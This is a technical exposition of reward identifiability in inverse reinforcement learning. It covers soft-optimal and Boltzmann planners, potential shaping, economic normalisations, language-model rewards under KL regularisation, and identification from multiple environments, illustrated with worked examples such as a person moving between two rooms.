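$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the random next state. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the *optimal advantage*. It is zero for the best action and negative for every other action, by the amount the agent loses if it takes that action once.

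The *optimal planner* takes only actions whose advantage is zero. The *Boltzmann-rational planner* also takes worse actions, but less often the more they cost:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(A^*(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(A^*(s,a')/\lambda\right)} .$$

The number $\lambda > 0$ is the *temperature*. At temperatures near zero, the agent almost always picks the best action, and at very high temperatures it picks nearly at random.

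The *soft-optimal planner* maximises expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action probabilities at each step. Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$, measures how random a choice is. The best policy for this combined objective is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q_\lambda(s,a) - V_\lambda(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

with

$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_\lambda(s')], \qquad V_\lambda(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\left(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda\right).$$

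The soft value $V_\lambda$ is a smoothed maximum that rises when the agent has more good options. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single button worth 1, and another leads to a room with two buttons worth 1 each. Let $\lambda = 1$, with no discounting. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each door half the time, because the best reward behind each is 1. For a soft-optimal agent the second room is worth $1 + \log 2$, so it picks that door two times in three.

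### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Rearranging the definitions of $Q^*$ and $A^*$ gives an identity that holds for every reward:

$$R(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + V^*(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')].$$

An observer who watches an optimal agent doesn't know $V^*$. The observer does know that the advantage is zero for the actions the agent takes and at most zero for the others. So a reward makes $\pi$ optimal exactly when we can write it as

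$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - c(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any function of the state and $c$ is any cost that is never negative and is zero for the actions in $\pi$. To see that every such reward works, note that $V(s)$ equals the maximum over actions of $R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Only the optimal value function satisfies that equation, so $V = V^*$ and the actions with zero cost are optimal. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards that also depend on the next state.

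This set is very large. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. We can choose $V$ in $n$ dimensions and, if the agent takes one action per state, the costs in another $n(k-1)$, for a total of $nk$. Watching an optimal agent therefore only imposes inequalities on the reward and does not reduce the dimension of the set.

Ng and Russell (2000) found these inequalities for rewards that depend on the state alone. Write the reward as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that always takes action $a$. The values of the states are then $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$, and the policy is optimal if and only if

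$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0$$

in every entry and for every action $a$. In words, the next state must be worth at least as much on average after the policy's action as after any other action. The condition is linear in $R$, so any solution still works after multiplication by a positive number, and the sum of two solutions is another solution. The zero reward passes with $0 \geq 0$ everywhere, and so does every constant reward.

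To choose among the rewards that fit a policy, Ng and Russell picked one that makes the policy's actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This gives a definite answer, but the behaviour contains no evidence that the agent's true reward has a wide margin.

Skalse and colleagues instead exclude the zero reward by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time. They consider this assumption demanding but not very risky for computing a good policy. If it is false, some good actions may be suboptimal under the inferred reward, but no bad action will be optimal. They also ignore how often the agent picks each of several equally good actions, since it could otherwise encode its entire reward function in the decimal places of a single probability.

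### Potential shaping

The free function $V$ in these formulas is a case of *potential shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward for each transition to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a run $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

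From a given starting state $s_0$, the total reward of every policy falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so each policy's regret is unchanged and the optimal policies stay optimal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, while studying how to speed up learning by giving an agent bonus rewards for progress. As an example of how such bonuses can fail, they describe a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards a goal and not penalised for moving away. A bonus derived from a potential subtracts about as much reward when the agent moves away as it added when the agent approached. They also proved a converse, that any bonus not derived from a potential changes the optimal policy for some environment and some original reward.

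For runs of fixed length without discounting, the potential can depend on the whole history, and the added terms sum to $\Phi(h_n) - \Phi(h_0)$. By convention the potential is zero when the run ends, so shaping changes the return of every complete history by the same constant, $-\Phi(h_0)$. The earlier example of giving rewards of 100 and then $-99$ for the history $x0x1$, instead of 0 and then 1, is potential shaping with $\Phi(x0) = 100$. Without the convention, $\Phi(h_n)$ could be any function of the complete history, and shaping could turn any return function into any other.

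### Rewards that fit a noisy policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, solved the problem for the soft-optimal planner. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ gives every action a positive probability, and that the observer knows the temperature, the discount rate and the environment. Then the rewards that produce $\pi$ are exactly

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

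for any function $V$ of the state.

One direction follows from rearranging the soft-optimal formulas. For the other, pick any $V$, define $R$ by the formula, and substitute it into the equation for the soft value:

$$\lambda \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]}{\lambda}\right) = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{V(s)/\lambda} = V(s).$$

The last step holds because the action probabilities sum to 1. So $V$ satisfies the soft value equation. That equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the soft value for this reward, and the planner's policy is $\pi$.

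Cao and colleagues confirm the result by counting. The reward has $nk$ numbers, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one value of $V$ for each state.

The same argument works for the Boltzmann-rational planner. Its best action in each state is the most probable one, so the advantage is $\lambda$ times the log of an action's probability relative to the highest probability in that state. The three planners then differ only in what we add to $V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$:

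| Planner | Added term | Dimensions left, of $nk$ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one action per state | Zero for the action taken, any number up to zero for the others | $nk$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\lambda \log \dfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)}$ | $n$ |
| Soft-optimal | $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ | $n$ |

Noisy agents are much more informative than optimal ones. An optimal agent never takes a bad action, so the observer cannot tell whether that action is slightly worse than the best one or far worse. The rate at which a noisy agent takes the action depends on this difference.

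To see how different the remaining rewards can look, consider a person who lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step either stays or goes to the other room. In A the person goes to B with probability 0.8, and in B the person stays with probability 0.8. Let the planner be soft-optimal with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. All three of the following rewards produce exactly this behaviour:

| $V(A),\ V(B)$ | Stay in A | Go from A to B | Stay in B | Go from B to A |
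|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0,\ 0$ | $-1.61$ | $-0.22$ | $-0.22$ | $-1.61$ |
| $0,\ 1.54$ | $-1.61$ | $-1.61$ | $-0.07$ | $-0.07$ |
| $0,\ -20$ | $-1.61$ | $17.78$ | $-2.22$ | $-21.61$ |

With $V(B) = 0$, the person prefers whichever action ends in B. With $V(B) = 1.54$, the person likes being in B and doesn't care about the actions themselves. With $V(B) = -20$, the person finds staying in B slightly worse than staying in A, but gets a big reward for walking in and an even bigger penalty for walking out. (The Boltzmann-rational planner allows the same rewards here, because the person is equally decisive in both rooms. If the person were more decisive in one of them, the two planners would generally give different sets.)

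If $V$ is zero everywhere, the reward equals $\lambda \log \pi$, which describes a person with no interest in the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods in effect assume a constant $V$, and so treat the demonstrator as short-sighted.

With the choice $V = 0$, IRL can also come close to behaviour cloning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that fitting a set of candidate policies by maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of IRL in which the candidate rewards are $\lambda$ times the logs of those policies. So if the observer puts no other limits on the reward, it contains no information that a cloned policy lacks.

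### When the ambiguity is harmless

How the observer plans to use the reward determines whether it matters which row of the table is right. In their general framework for this question, Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ that maps the true reward to the data an observer would have after watching forever. Two rewards belong to the same group if $f$ gives the same data for both. These groups form the *invariance partition* of $f$. Even with unlimited data, the observer can learn only which group contains the true reward.

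The thing that the observer wants to compute, such as an optimal policy, is another function $g$ of the reward, with its own partition. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for this use if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

so that every group for $f$ lies inside a single group for $g$. The same test ranks sources of data against each other. If the groups for one source always lie inside the groups for another, an observer learns at least as much from the source with the smaller groups.

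Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state, which introduces another kind of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 10 in one state and 0 in the other has the same average as a reward of 5 in both, so an agent that maximises expected reward behaves the same way in either case. They call any change that preserves these averages a *redistribution* over next states. A redistribution can also change the rewards for impossible transitions arbitrarily. They prove that redistribution and potential shaping together account for all the ambiguity in a reward inferred from a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy.

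An observer who knew $Q^*$ would know the reward up to redistribution. A noisy policy determines the reward only up to redistribution and shaping, and an optimal policy is also compatible with many other changes to the reward. All three determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy for the environment the observer watched.

In this ranking, an observer learns more from a person who sometimes errs when comparing two pieces of behaviour than from one who never does, provided the errors follow a Boltzmann distribution and so become more frequent as the two get closer in value. The observer can infer from the error rate how large the difference in value is, whereas perfect comparisons reveal only the order. The order is sometimes not enough to guide a choice. A helper who knows only that one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than nothing, can't tell whether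 to take the second for certain or accept a coin toss between the first and nothing.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a stronger result about comparing policies under the soft-optimal planner. An observer can calculate how much better one policy is than another for the agent by using $\log \pi$ as the reward (with $\lambda = 1$). Every compatible reward gives the same difference, as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same.

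We can check this with the two rooms. Someone who starts in A and stays there forever gets $-1.61$ per step, for a total of $-16.09$ under all three rewards. Someone who goes to B and stays there gets a total of $-2.23$ under the first reward. Under the third, the large reward for going to B contributes 17.78 and the time in B contributes $-20.01$, which again total $-2.23$. The advantage of moving is therefore 13.86 under all three rewards.

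An observer can also predict behavior after some changes to the situation without knowing the true reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this is possible when a soft-optimal agent loses one of its options, for example when a platform removes a product. It is also possible when a known term, such as a tax, is added to the reward, because adding the same tax to the original reward and to a shaped version of it leaves the two differing only by shaping. To predict how people would buy cars under a lower tax, a government needs to know how much they value money, but it does not need to find the one true reward.

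These guarantees may no longer hold if the environment changes. Suppose the door from A to B jams, so anyone who tries it stays in A. A helper that uses the third reward in the table as a reward for the action gets 17.78 each time it pushes the jammed door. If it starts in B, it will take the 21.61 penalty for leaving and then push the door forever. With the second reward, it would stay in B.

If the reward depends on the next state, the situation is worse, because "pushed the door and stayed in A" never happened before, so nothing the observer saw constrains its reward. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for all state–action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments. For any expected rewards we choose for those pairs in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits the old data perfectly. Restricting the reward to states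 and actions rules out redistribution, but the jammed door shows that this doesn't solve the whole problem.

### Normalisation in economics

Economists arrived at the same model in a different way. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent is perfectly rational, and each action carries a random bonus at every step. The agent sees these bonuses before choosing but an observer does not, so the choices look random. John Rust (1987) used a model of this kind to study when the manager of a bus fleet replaces engines.

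Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the proof that this agent and the soft-optimal agent are indistinguishable. Suppose the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, with scale 1 and mean zero. The probability that an action has the highest total of long-run value and bonus is then

$$\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')},$$

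and the expected size of that highest total is $\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')$. These are the soft-optimal formulas with $\lambda = 1$. The same reward therefore gives the same action probabilities and the same distribution of runs in both models.

The two accounts still imply different ways to help the person. When the person in room B goes to A one time in five, this may be noise, which a helper could usefully remove. Or the person may have a good reason to go to A on those occasions, in which case a helper that always kept them in B would be overriding good decisions. The helper could not tell from any record of states and actions which account was correct.

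Economists usually want one definite reward, so they add a *normalisation*, a condition that picks one member of the compatible set. Hotz and Miller (1993) showed that choice probabilities determine the differences between the long-run values of actions. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that if the analyst fixes the discount rate, the distribution of the private bonuses and the reward of one reference action in every state, the choices determine the remaining rewards.

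Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by letting the analyst fix the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy, rather than the reward of one action. If that average is set to zero, the reward can be calculated in two steps. The analyst first treats $\log \pi$ as a reward and computes the long-run value of each action, assuming that the agent follows the reference policy afterwards. The analyst then subtracts, in each state, the average of these values under the reference policy.

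In the two-room example, let staying be the reference action, with a reward of zero. With $\log \pi$ as the reward, staying in A forever is worth $-16.09$, and going to B and staying there is worth $-2.23$. The normalised reward for going from A to B is the difference, 13.86, and the reward for going back is $-13.86$. If we instead require the two rewards in each room to sum to zero, actions that end in B get 0.69 and actions that end in A get $-0.69$.

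So one analyst reports a person who is happy to stay in either room but loves moving in one direction and hates moving in the other. A second analyst, with the same data, reports a person with a mild preference for B. Both reports correctly predict how the person behaves in these rooms. A normalisation is a substantive claim about the person only if there are outside grounds for it, for example if the reference action is "do nothing" and doing nothing in fact brings no immediate reward. Without such grounds, the size of an individual reward means very little, and predictions about a changed environment depend on an arbitrary choice of normalisation.

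Analysts also usually set the temperature to 1, because doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged. A reward of 0.69 then means 0.69 times the person's temperature, which controls how random their choices are.

The recent paper *Fast Rates* extends the identification results from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, it also proves that the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of observed runs. This error measure excludes changes that don't affect behaviour, so the fast rate applies only to the identifiable part of the reward. In other recent work, van der Laan and colleagues provide confidence intervals for quantities such as the value of a new policy, without assuming a simple form for the reward.

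*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) brings together the results for the standard planners and develops tools for analysing new ones. The results so far assume that the agent discounts the future by a constant factor per step, but people often seem to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that for such agents, complete knowledge of the policy is generally not enough to work out which policy would be best for the agent's reward, even when the environment stays the same.

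### Eleven free dimensions out of sixteen

The two-button machine is small enough that we can find every compatible reward by hand. Suppose the person is soft-optimal with a known temperature $\lambda$ and no discounting, and both displays are possible after every press. A return function assigns one number to each of the 16 complete histories, and the observer knows the person's probability of pressing $x$ at each of the five decision points.

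At the second press, the person compares the expected returns of the two buttons, so only each button's average return over the final display matters. For each of the eight combinations of first press, first display and second press, we can raise the return for a final 0 and lower it for a final 1 without changing the average. This gives eight free dimensions.

Eight averages remain. The choice probabilities after $x0$, $x1$, $y0$ and $y1$ fix the difference between the two buttons' averages at each point, which determines four of the eight dimensions. The other four are the soft values of these partial histories.

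At the first press, the person compares the average soft value after $x$ with the average after $y$. We can move value from $x0$ to $x1$, or from $y0$ to $y1$, without changing these averages, which gives two more free dimensions. The probability of pressing $x$ first determines the difference between the averages. The last free dimension is a constant added to all 16 returns.

So five dimensions are settled and 11 are free: ten redistributions over observations and one constant. In a formula, the compatible returns are

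$$R(a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2) = \lambda \log \pi(a_1) + \lambda \log \pi(a_2 \mid a_1 o_1) + C + d_1(a_1 o_1) + d_2(a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2),$$

where $d_1$ averages to zero over the first display and $d_2$ averages to zero over the second. The first two terms are $\lambda$ times the log of the action factors in the probability of the history. Potential shaping contributes only the constant $C$, because it changes all complete histories equally.

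For example, suppose the person is equally likely to open with either button and then matches the display nine times out of ten, with $\lambda = 1$. A return of 2.20 (the log of 9) for a match and 0 for a mismatch fits this behavior. Adding 100 to that return whenever the first display is 1 and subtracting 100 whenever it is 0 fits equally well, because the person cannot influence the first display. Under this second return, the person cares far more about the first display than about matching.

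The mistake does no harm on this machine, because no helper can influence the display either. All the free terms except $C$ average to zero under every policy, so each policy has the same regret under every compatible reward. But on a machine where opening with $x$ always shows 0 and opening with $y$ always shows 1, a helper that has learned only about matching may open with $x$ and lose 200.

These numbers depend on the planner. If the observer doesn't know the temperature, the scale of the reward is also free, unless the person presses both buttons equally often at every point. If the person is optimal and always takes a single best action, the policy gives only inequalities on the reward, which leave all 16 dimensions free.

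### Language models

Language models are an unusual case, because their developers often know the planner. A common way to train a chatbot starts with a *reference model*, which can already write fluent text. The developers then adjust it to get high scores from a reward function, with a penalty for moving away from the reference. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, training aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

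If the reference model chose uniformly among all responses, the penalty would be an entropy bonus apart from a constant, and this would be the soft-optimal planner with a single decision. The solution has the same form too:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. An observer who has both models and knows $\lambda$ can therefore work out the reward up to one unknown term per prompt.

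For example, let $\lambda = 0.1$, and suppose training raised the probability of one answer from 1% to 4% and left another at 2%. The first answer's reward is higher than the second's by $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14. We cannot tell from the two models whether both answers were good or both terrible, or how either compares with an answer to a different prompt.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) turns this formula into a training method. It uses people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, so the unknown term cancels. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the choices, without a separate reward model.

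A response is also a sequence of decisions, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Choosing a token determines the next state, which is the text so far plus that token, so there is no redistribution among possible next states. Shaping is still possible, and although it cancels over the whole response except for the prompt term, it allows almost any reward for each token. We therefore can't tell from the formula which sentence of a good answer earned the score.

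A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token before converting these scores to probabilities. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the logits as the long-run values $Q_\lambda$ and calculates the tokens' rewards from them. This choice determines $V$, but it uses information from inside the network. Adding the same number to all the logits at one point changes the inferred rewards without changing the model's behaviour.

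In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to language models trained to be less toxic. The inferred rewards predicted human preferences with up to about 80% accuracy, but different rewards could account for the same model. Agreement with human preferences is evidence that a reward captures something about toxicity, but it does not directly test whether the reward is the one used in training.

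Obtaining a reward from the formula is no evidence that the reward is correct. The log ratio exists for any two models that give positive probability to the same responses, even if a developer made the second by copying another chatbot or stopped its training halfway. It equals the training reward, up to the prompt terms, only if training optimised this objective and came close to its maximum.

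## What more environments, other discount rates and limits on the reward add

When the planner is known to be soft-optimal, one policy in one environment leaves one free number per state. The compatible rewards are $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ plus a shaping term $w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')]$, where $w$ can be any function of the state. But the shaping term depends on the environment's transition probabilities and on the agent's discount rate. If either of them changes, two rewards that used to produce the same behaviour will often produce different behaviour, and an observer who sees the new behaviour can tell them apart. (This doesn't help if the planner is unrestricted, since such a planner can contain a separate list of actions for every environment.)

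### Choosing the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an observer who can choose the agent's environments. They assume that the agent is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. They call an ambiguity *representational* if no experiment could remove it. Examples are the reward's scale and zero point, and the possibility that the agent wants nothing. An ambiguity is *experimental* if different rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

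Suppose an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also like square $y$ a little and pass through it when $y$ is on a shortest route. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away, then it values $y$, and the distances give some information about how much.

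An observer who can build any environment can remove all the experimental ambiguity, and Amin and Singh give a fast method for doing so. The observer first finds the best state with a knockout tournament, pairing the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state. The observer then makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state $s$, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha_s$ and to the best state otherwise. Adjusting $\alpha_s$ until the agent is indifferent gives the value of $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and each experiment halves the remaining error for every state at once. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 27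 experiments are enough.

Nobody can rearrange a real person's world like this. Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can use only certain environments. They propose choosing, at each step, the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards, and they prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also tested how accurately the reward can be estimated from a single environment, using 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. The best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 on at least one square.

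### Two discount rates or two environments

If the agent is soft-optimal, the observer doesn't need carefully designed gambles, because the agent's error rates contain information about the sizes of rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that two policies are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant if they come from the same reward under different discount rates or sufficiently different transition probabilities.

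Let $\mathcal{K}_i$ be the set of all shaping terms $w(s) - \gamma_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[w(s')]$ for setting $i$, where a setting is an environment and a discount rate. If two rewards both fit the observed policies in settings 1 and 2, their difference is in both $\mathcal{K}_1$ and $\mathcal{K}_2$. So the observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions in both sets.

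Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. Let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in setting $i$, with $n$ states and $k$ actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1 .$$

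The left half of the columns spans $\mathcal{K}_1$ and the right half spans $\mathcal{K}_2$. Both spaces have dimension $n$, so the rank is $2n$ minus the dimension of their intersection, which always includes the constants.

Take the person who moves between rooms A and B, with $\lambda = 1$, and suppose the observer sees them once with a discount rate of 0.9 and once with 0.5. With the rows in the order "stay in A, stay in B, leave A, leave B", the matrix is

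$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & -0.9 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rank is 3, which is $2n - 1$, so the two policies settle the reward. At a discount rate of 0.9, the person chose the action ending in B 80% of the time from either room, and that was compatible with any value of $V(B) - V(A)$. If the discount rate changes to $\gamma$ and the reward stays the same, the log odds of choosing B become

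$$\log 4 - (0.9 - \gamma)\,\bigl(V(B) - V(A)\bigr),$$

so the new behaviour reveals the missing number. The next table compares the three rewards that the first policy could not separate. Its last column shows another way to separate them, which is to keep the discount rate at 0.9 and jam the door from A to B.

| What the person likes | Chooses B, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Chooses B, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Tries the jammed door from A |
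|---|---|---|---|
| Any action that ends in B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Being in B | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| Walking into B (and hates walking out) | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A person who only likes being in B has no reason to prefer a jammed door to standing still.

The extra data can also show that the assumptions are wrong. All three rewards, and every other reward that fits the first policy, predict the same percentage in both rooms at $\gamma = 0.5$. If the person chose B 68% of the time from A and 90% from B, no reward would fit both policies, so the observer would have to doubt the planner, the discount rates or the assumption that the reward stayed the same. However, this check misses many errors. If the two policies came from two different people, one who likes any action that ends in B and a less patient one who likes being in B, the observer would see 80% and then 68% and conclude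 that both like being in B.

With finite data, measurement errors matter more when the two settings are similar. With discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5, measuring 69% instead of 68% changes the estimate of $V(B)$ by about 0.12. With rates of 0.9 and 0.89, an error of one percentage point changes it by about 6. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the answer depends on how well conditioned the system of equations is. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can also change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test that allows for estimation error.

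### When a second policy doesn't settle it

If only the discount rate differs, the condition has a simple meaning. Suppose that two functions $w_1$ and $w_2$ give the same shaping term under $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and let $u = \gamma_1 w_1 - \gamma_2 w_2$. Rearranging gives

$$w_1(s) - w_2(s) = \mathbb{E}[u(s') \mid s, a].$$

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so neither does the expected value of $u$ at the next step. If this holds only when $u$ is a constant $c$, then $w_1 - w_2 = c$ too, and so $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,w_1 = (1 - \gamma_2)\,c$. That makes $w_1$ constant and identifies the reward. In matrix form, this condition on $u$ requires the stacked differences $P_{a_1} - P_{a_j}$ to have rank $n - 1$.

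This condition can fail with only three states. Suppose a person at home goes to either a café or a park, and from there can only go home. Only one row of the stacked matrix is nonzero, the one that compares the café with the park, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. The observer can learn whether the person prefers the café to the park, but not whether they like going out, because every policy spends the same steps at home. If the person can also stay at home, the rank becomes 2 and the observer can work out the reward up to a constant.

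The same problem arises whenever the state includes an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, that changes over time regardless of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Adding a reward for sunshine gives every policy the same expected bonus, so no behaviour can reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that with such a variable, no number of experts is enough, even if the weather is different for each expert. They note that these variables are common in economics and finance. But the condition seems easy to satisfy in randomly generated environments. It held in all 100 that they generated, each with 18 states and 5 actions.

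These results also assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it can also depend on the next state, potential shaping no longer involves the transition probabilities, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount rate. Observing policies in more environments therefore cannot remove this ambiguity, although observing them under a different discount rate can.

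### What a single environment can reveal

An observer can sometimes identify the reward function from one environment if the runs have a fixed length and the reward function is the same at every step. The agent's behaviour then changes as the end gets closer, which gives the observer some of the information that a second discount rate would. At the last step, the agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards because there is no future to consider.

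*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analysed this case for deterministic environments. In these environments, a soft-optimal agent takes a given path with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{total reward}/\lambda)$. By comparing these probabilities, an observer learns the total reward of every path from a given start, up to a constant. Kim and colleagues call this *weak* identifiability. *Strong* identifiability means the observer can also find the reward of every state–action pair, up to a constant.

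To get from totals to individual rewards, we need paths that combine the actions in enough different ways. Suppose the person with the café and the park can also stay at home, and makes two decisions starting from home. There are five possible paths and five rewards to find:

| Path | Stay home | Go to café | Go to park | Leave café | Leave park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
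| Stay, café | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, park | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Café, home | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Park, home | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table is triangular, so we can solve for the rewards one at a time. If the person can't stay at home, only the last two paths exist. Longer runs don't solve the problem either, because the person still leaves home the same number of times on every path of a given length.

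Kim and colleagues prove a general version for environments in which the agent can get from any state–action pair to any other. Strong identification is possible for sufficiently long runs if and only if the environment is *aperiodic*, which means that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough, so they advise a neuroscientist studying a mouse in a maze to make sure that the mouse can stand still.

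The formula for path probabilities is wrong for random environments, though Kim and colleagues found that people often assume it holds there. In their counterexample, one state has a reward 10 higher than the others, but every action leads to a uniformly random state, so the agent behaves exactly as it would under a constant reward. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random environments where the agent has enough control. In every state, it needs as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

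Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, replaced these structural conditions with a direct calculation. They treat the rewards and the soft values at every time step as unknowns in one system of linear equations, then check whether the rewards can vary by more than a constant. This takes polynomial time, whereas they note that checking Cao and colleagues' condition takes exponential time in the length of the run. On a 5-by-5 grid, with runs of 15 steps and moves that worked 90% of the time, the reward was strongly identifiable from any starting square. It stopped being identifiable when they removed transitions from a square to itself. We would expect this from the periodicity result, because if the grid is coloured like a chessboard, an agent that must always move alternates between black and white squares.

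### Restricting the reward

The observer can consider fewer rewards instead of collecting more data. A common restriction is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Shehab and colleagues show that the remaining candidates are then the compatible rewards that lie in the subspace spanned by the features. If no weighted sum of the features is a nonzero constant, this restriction can also remove the unknown constant.

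Rolland and colleagues give an example from finance in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. The model has 400 states. For two such firms, the rank of the matrix is 552 rather than the required 799, so 248 dimensions of the reward remain free. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment. This assumption lets them recover the weights exactly, as 1, 1 and $-1$.

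Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Rolland and colleagues point out that the rank condition for identifying such a reward from a single policy is the same as for identifying an unrestricted reward from two discount rates. In the two rooms, the restriction leaves only the reward for being in B, even if the person actually likes walking through the door, because both preferences produce the same behaviour at $\gamma = 0.9$. In other environments the behaviour can refute the restriction, since often no state-only reward fits a given policy. When one does fit, the observer still needs another reason to believe that the person doesn't care about actions.

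If goals can change over time, each time step has its own reward and its own free function of the state. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study two assumptions that reduce this ambiguity. One is that the reward changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run, keeping one reward for as long as it is compatible with the policy and starting a new one when it isn't. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The reward still isn't necessarily unique, since in a run with a single decision every compatible reward has zero changes.

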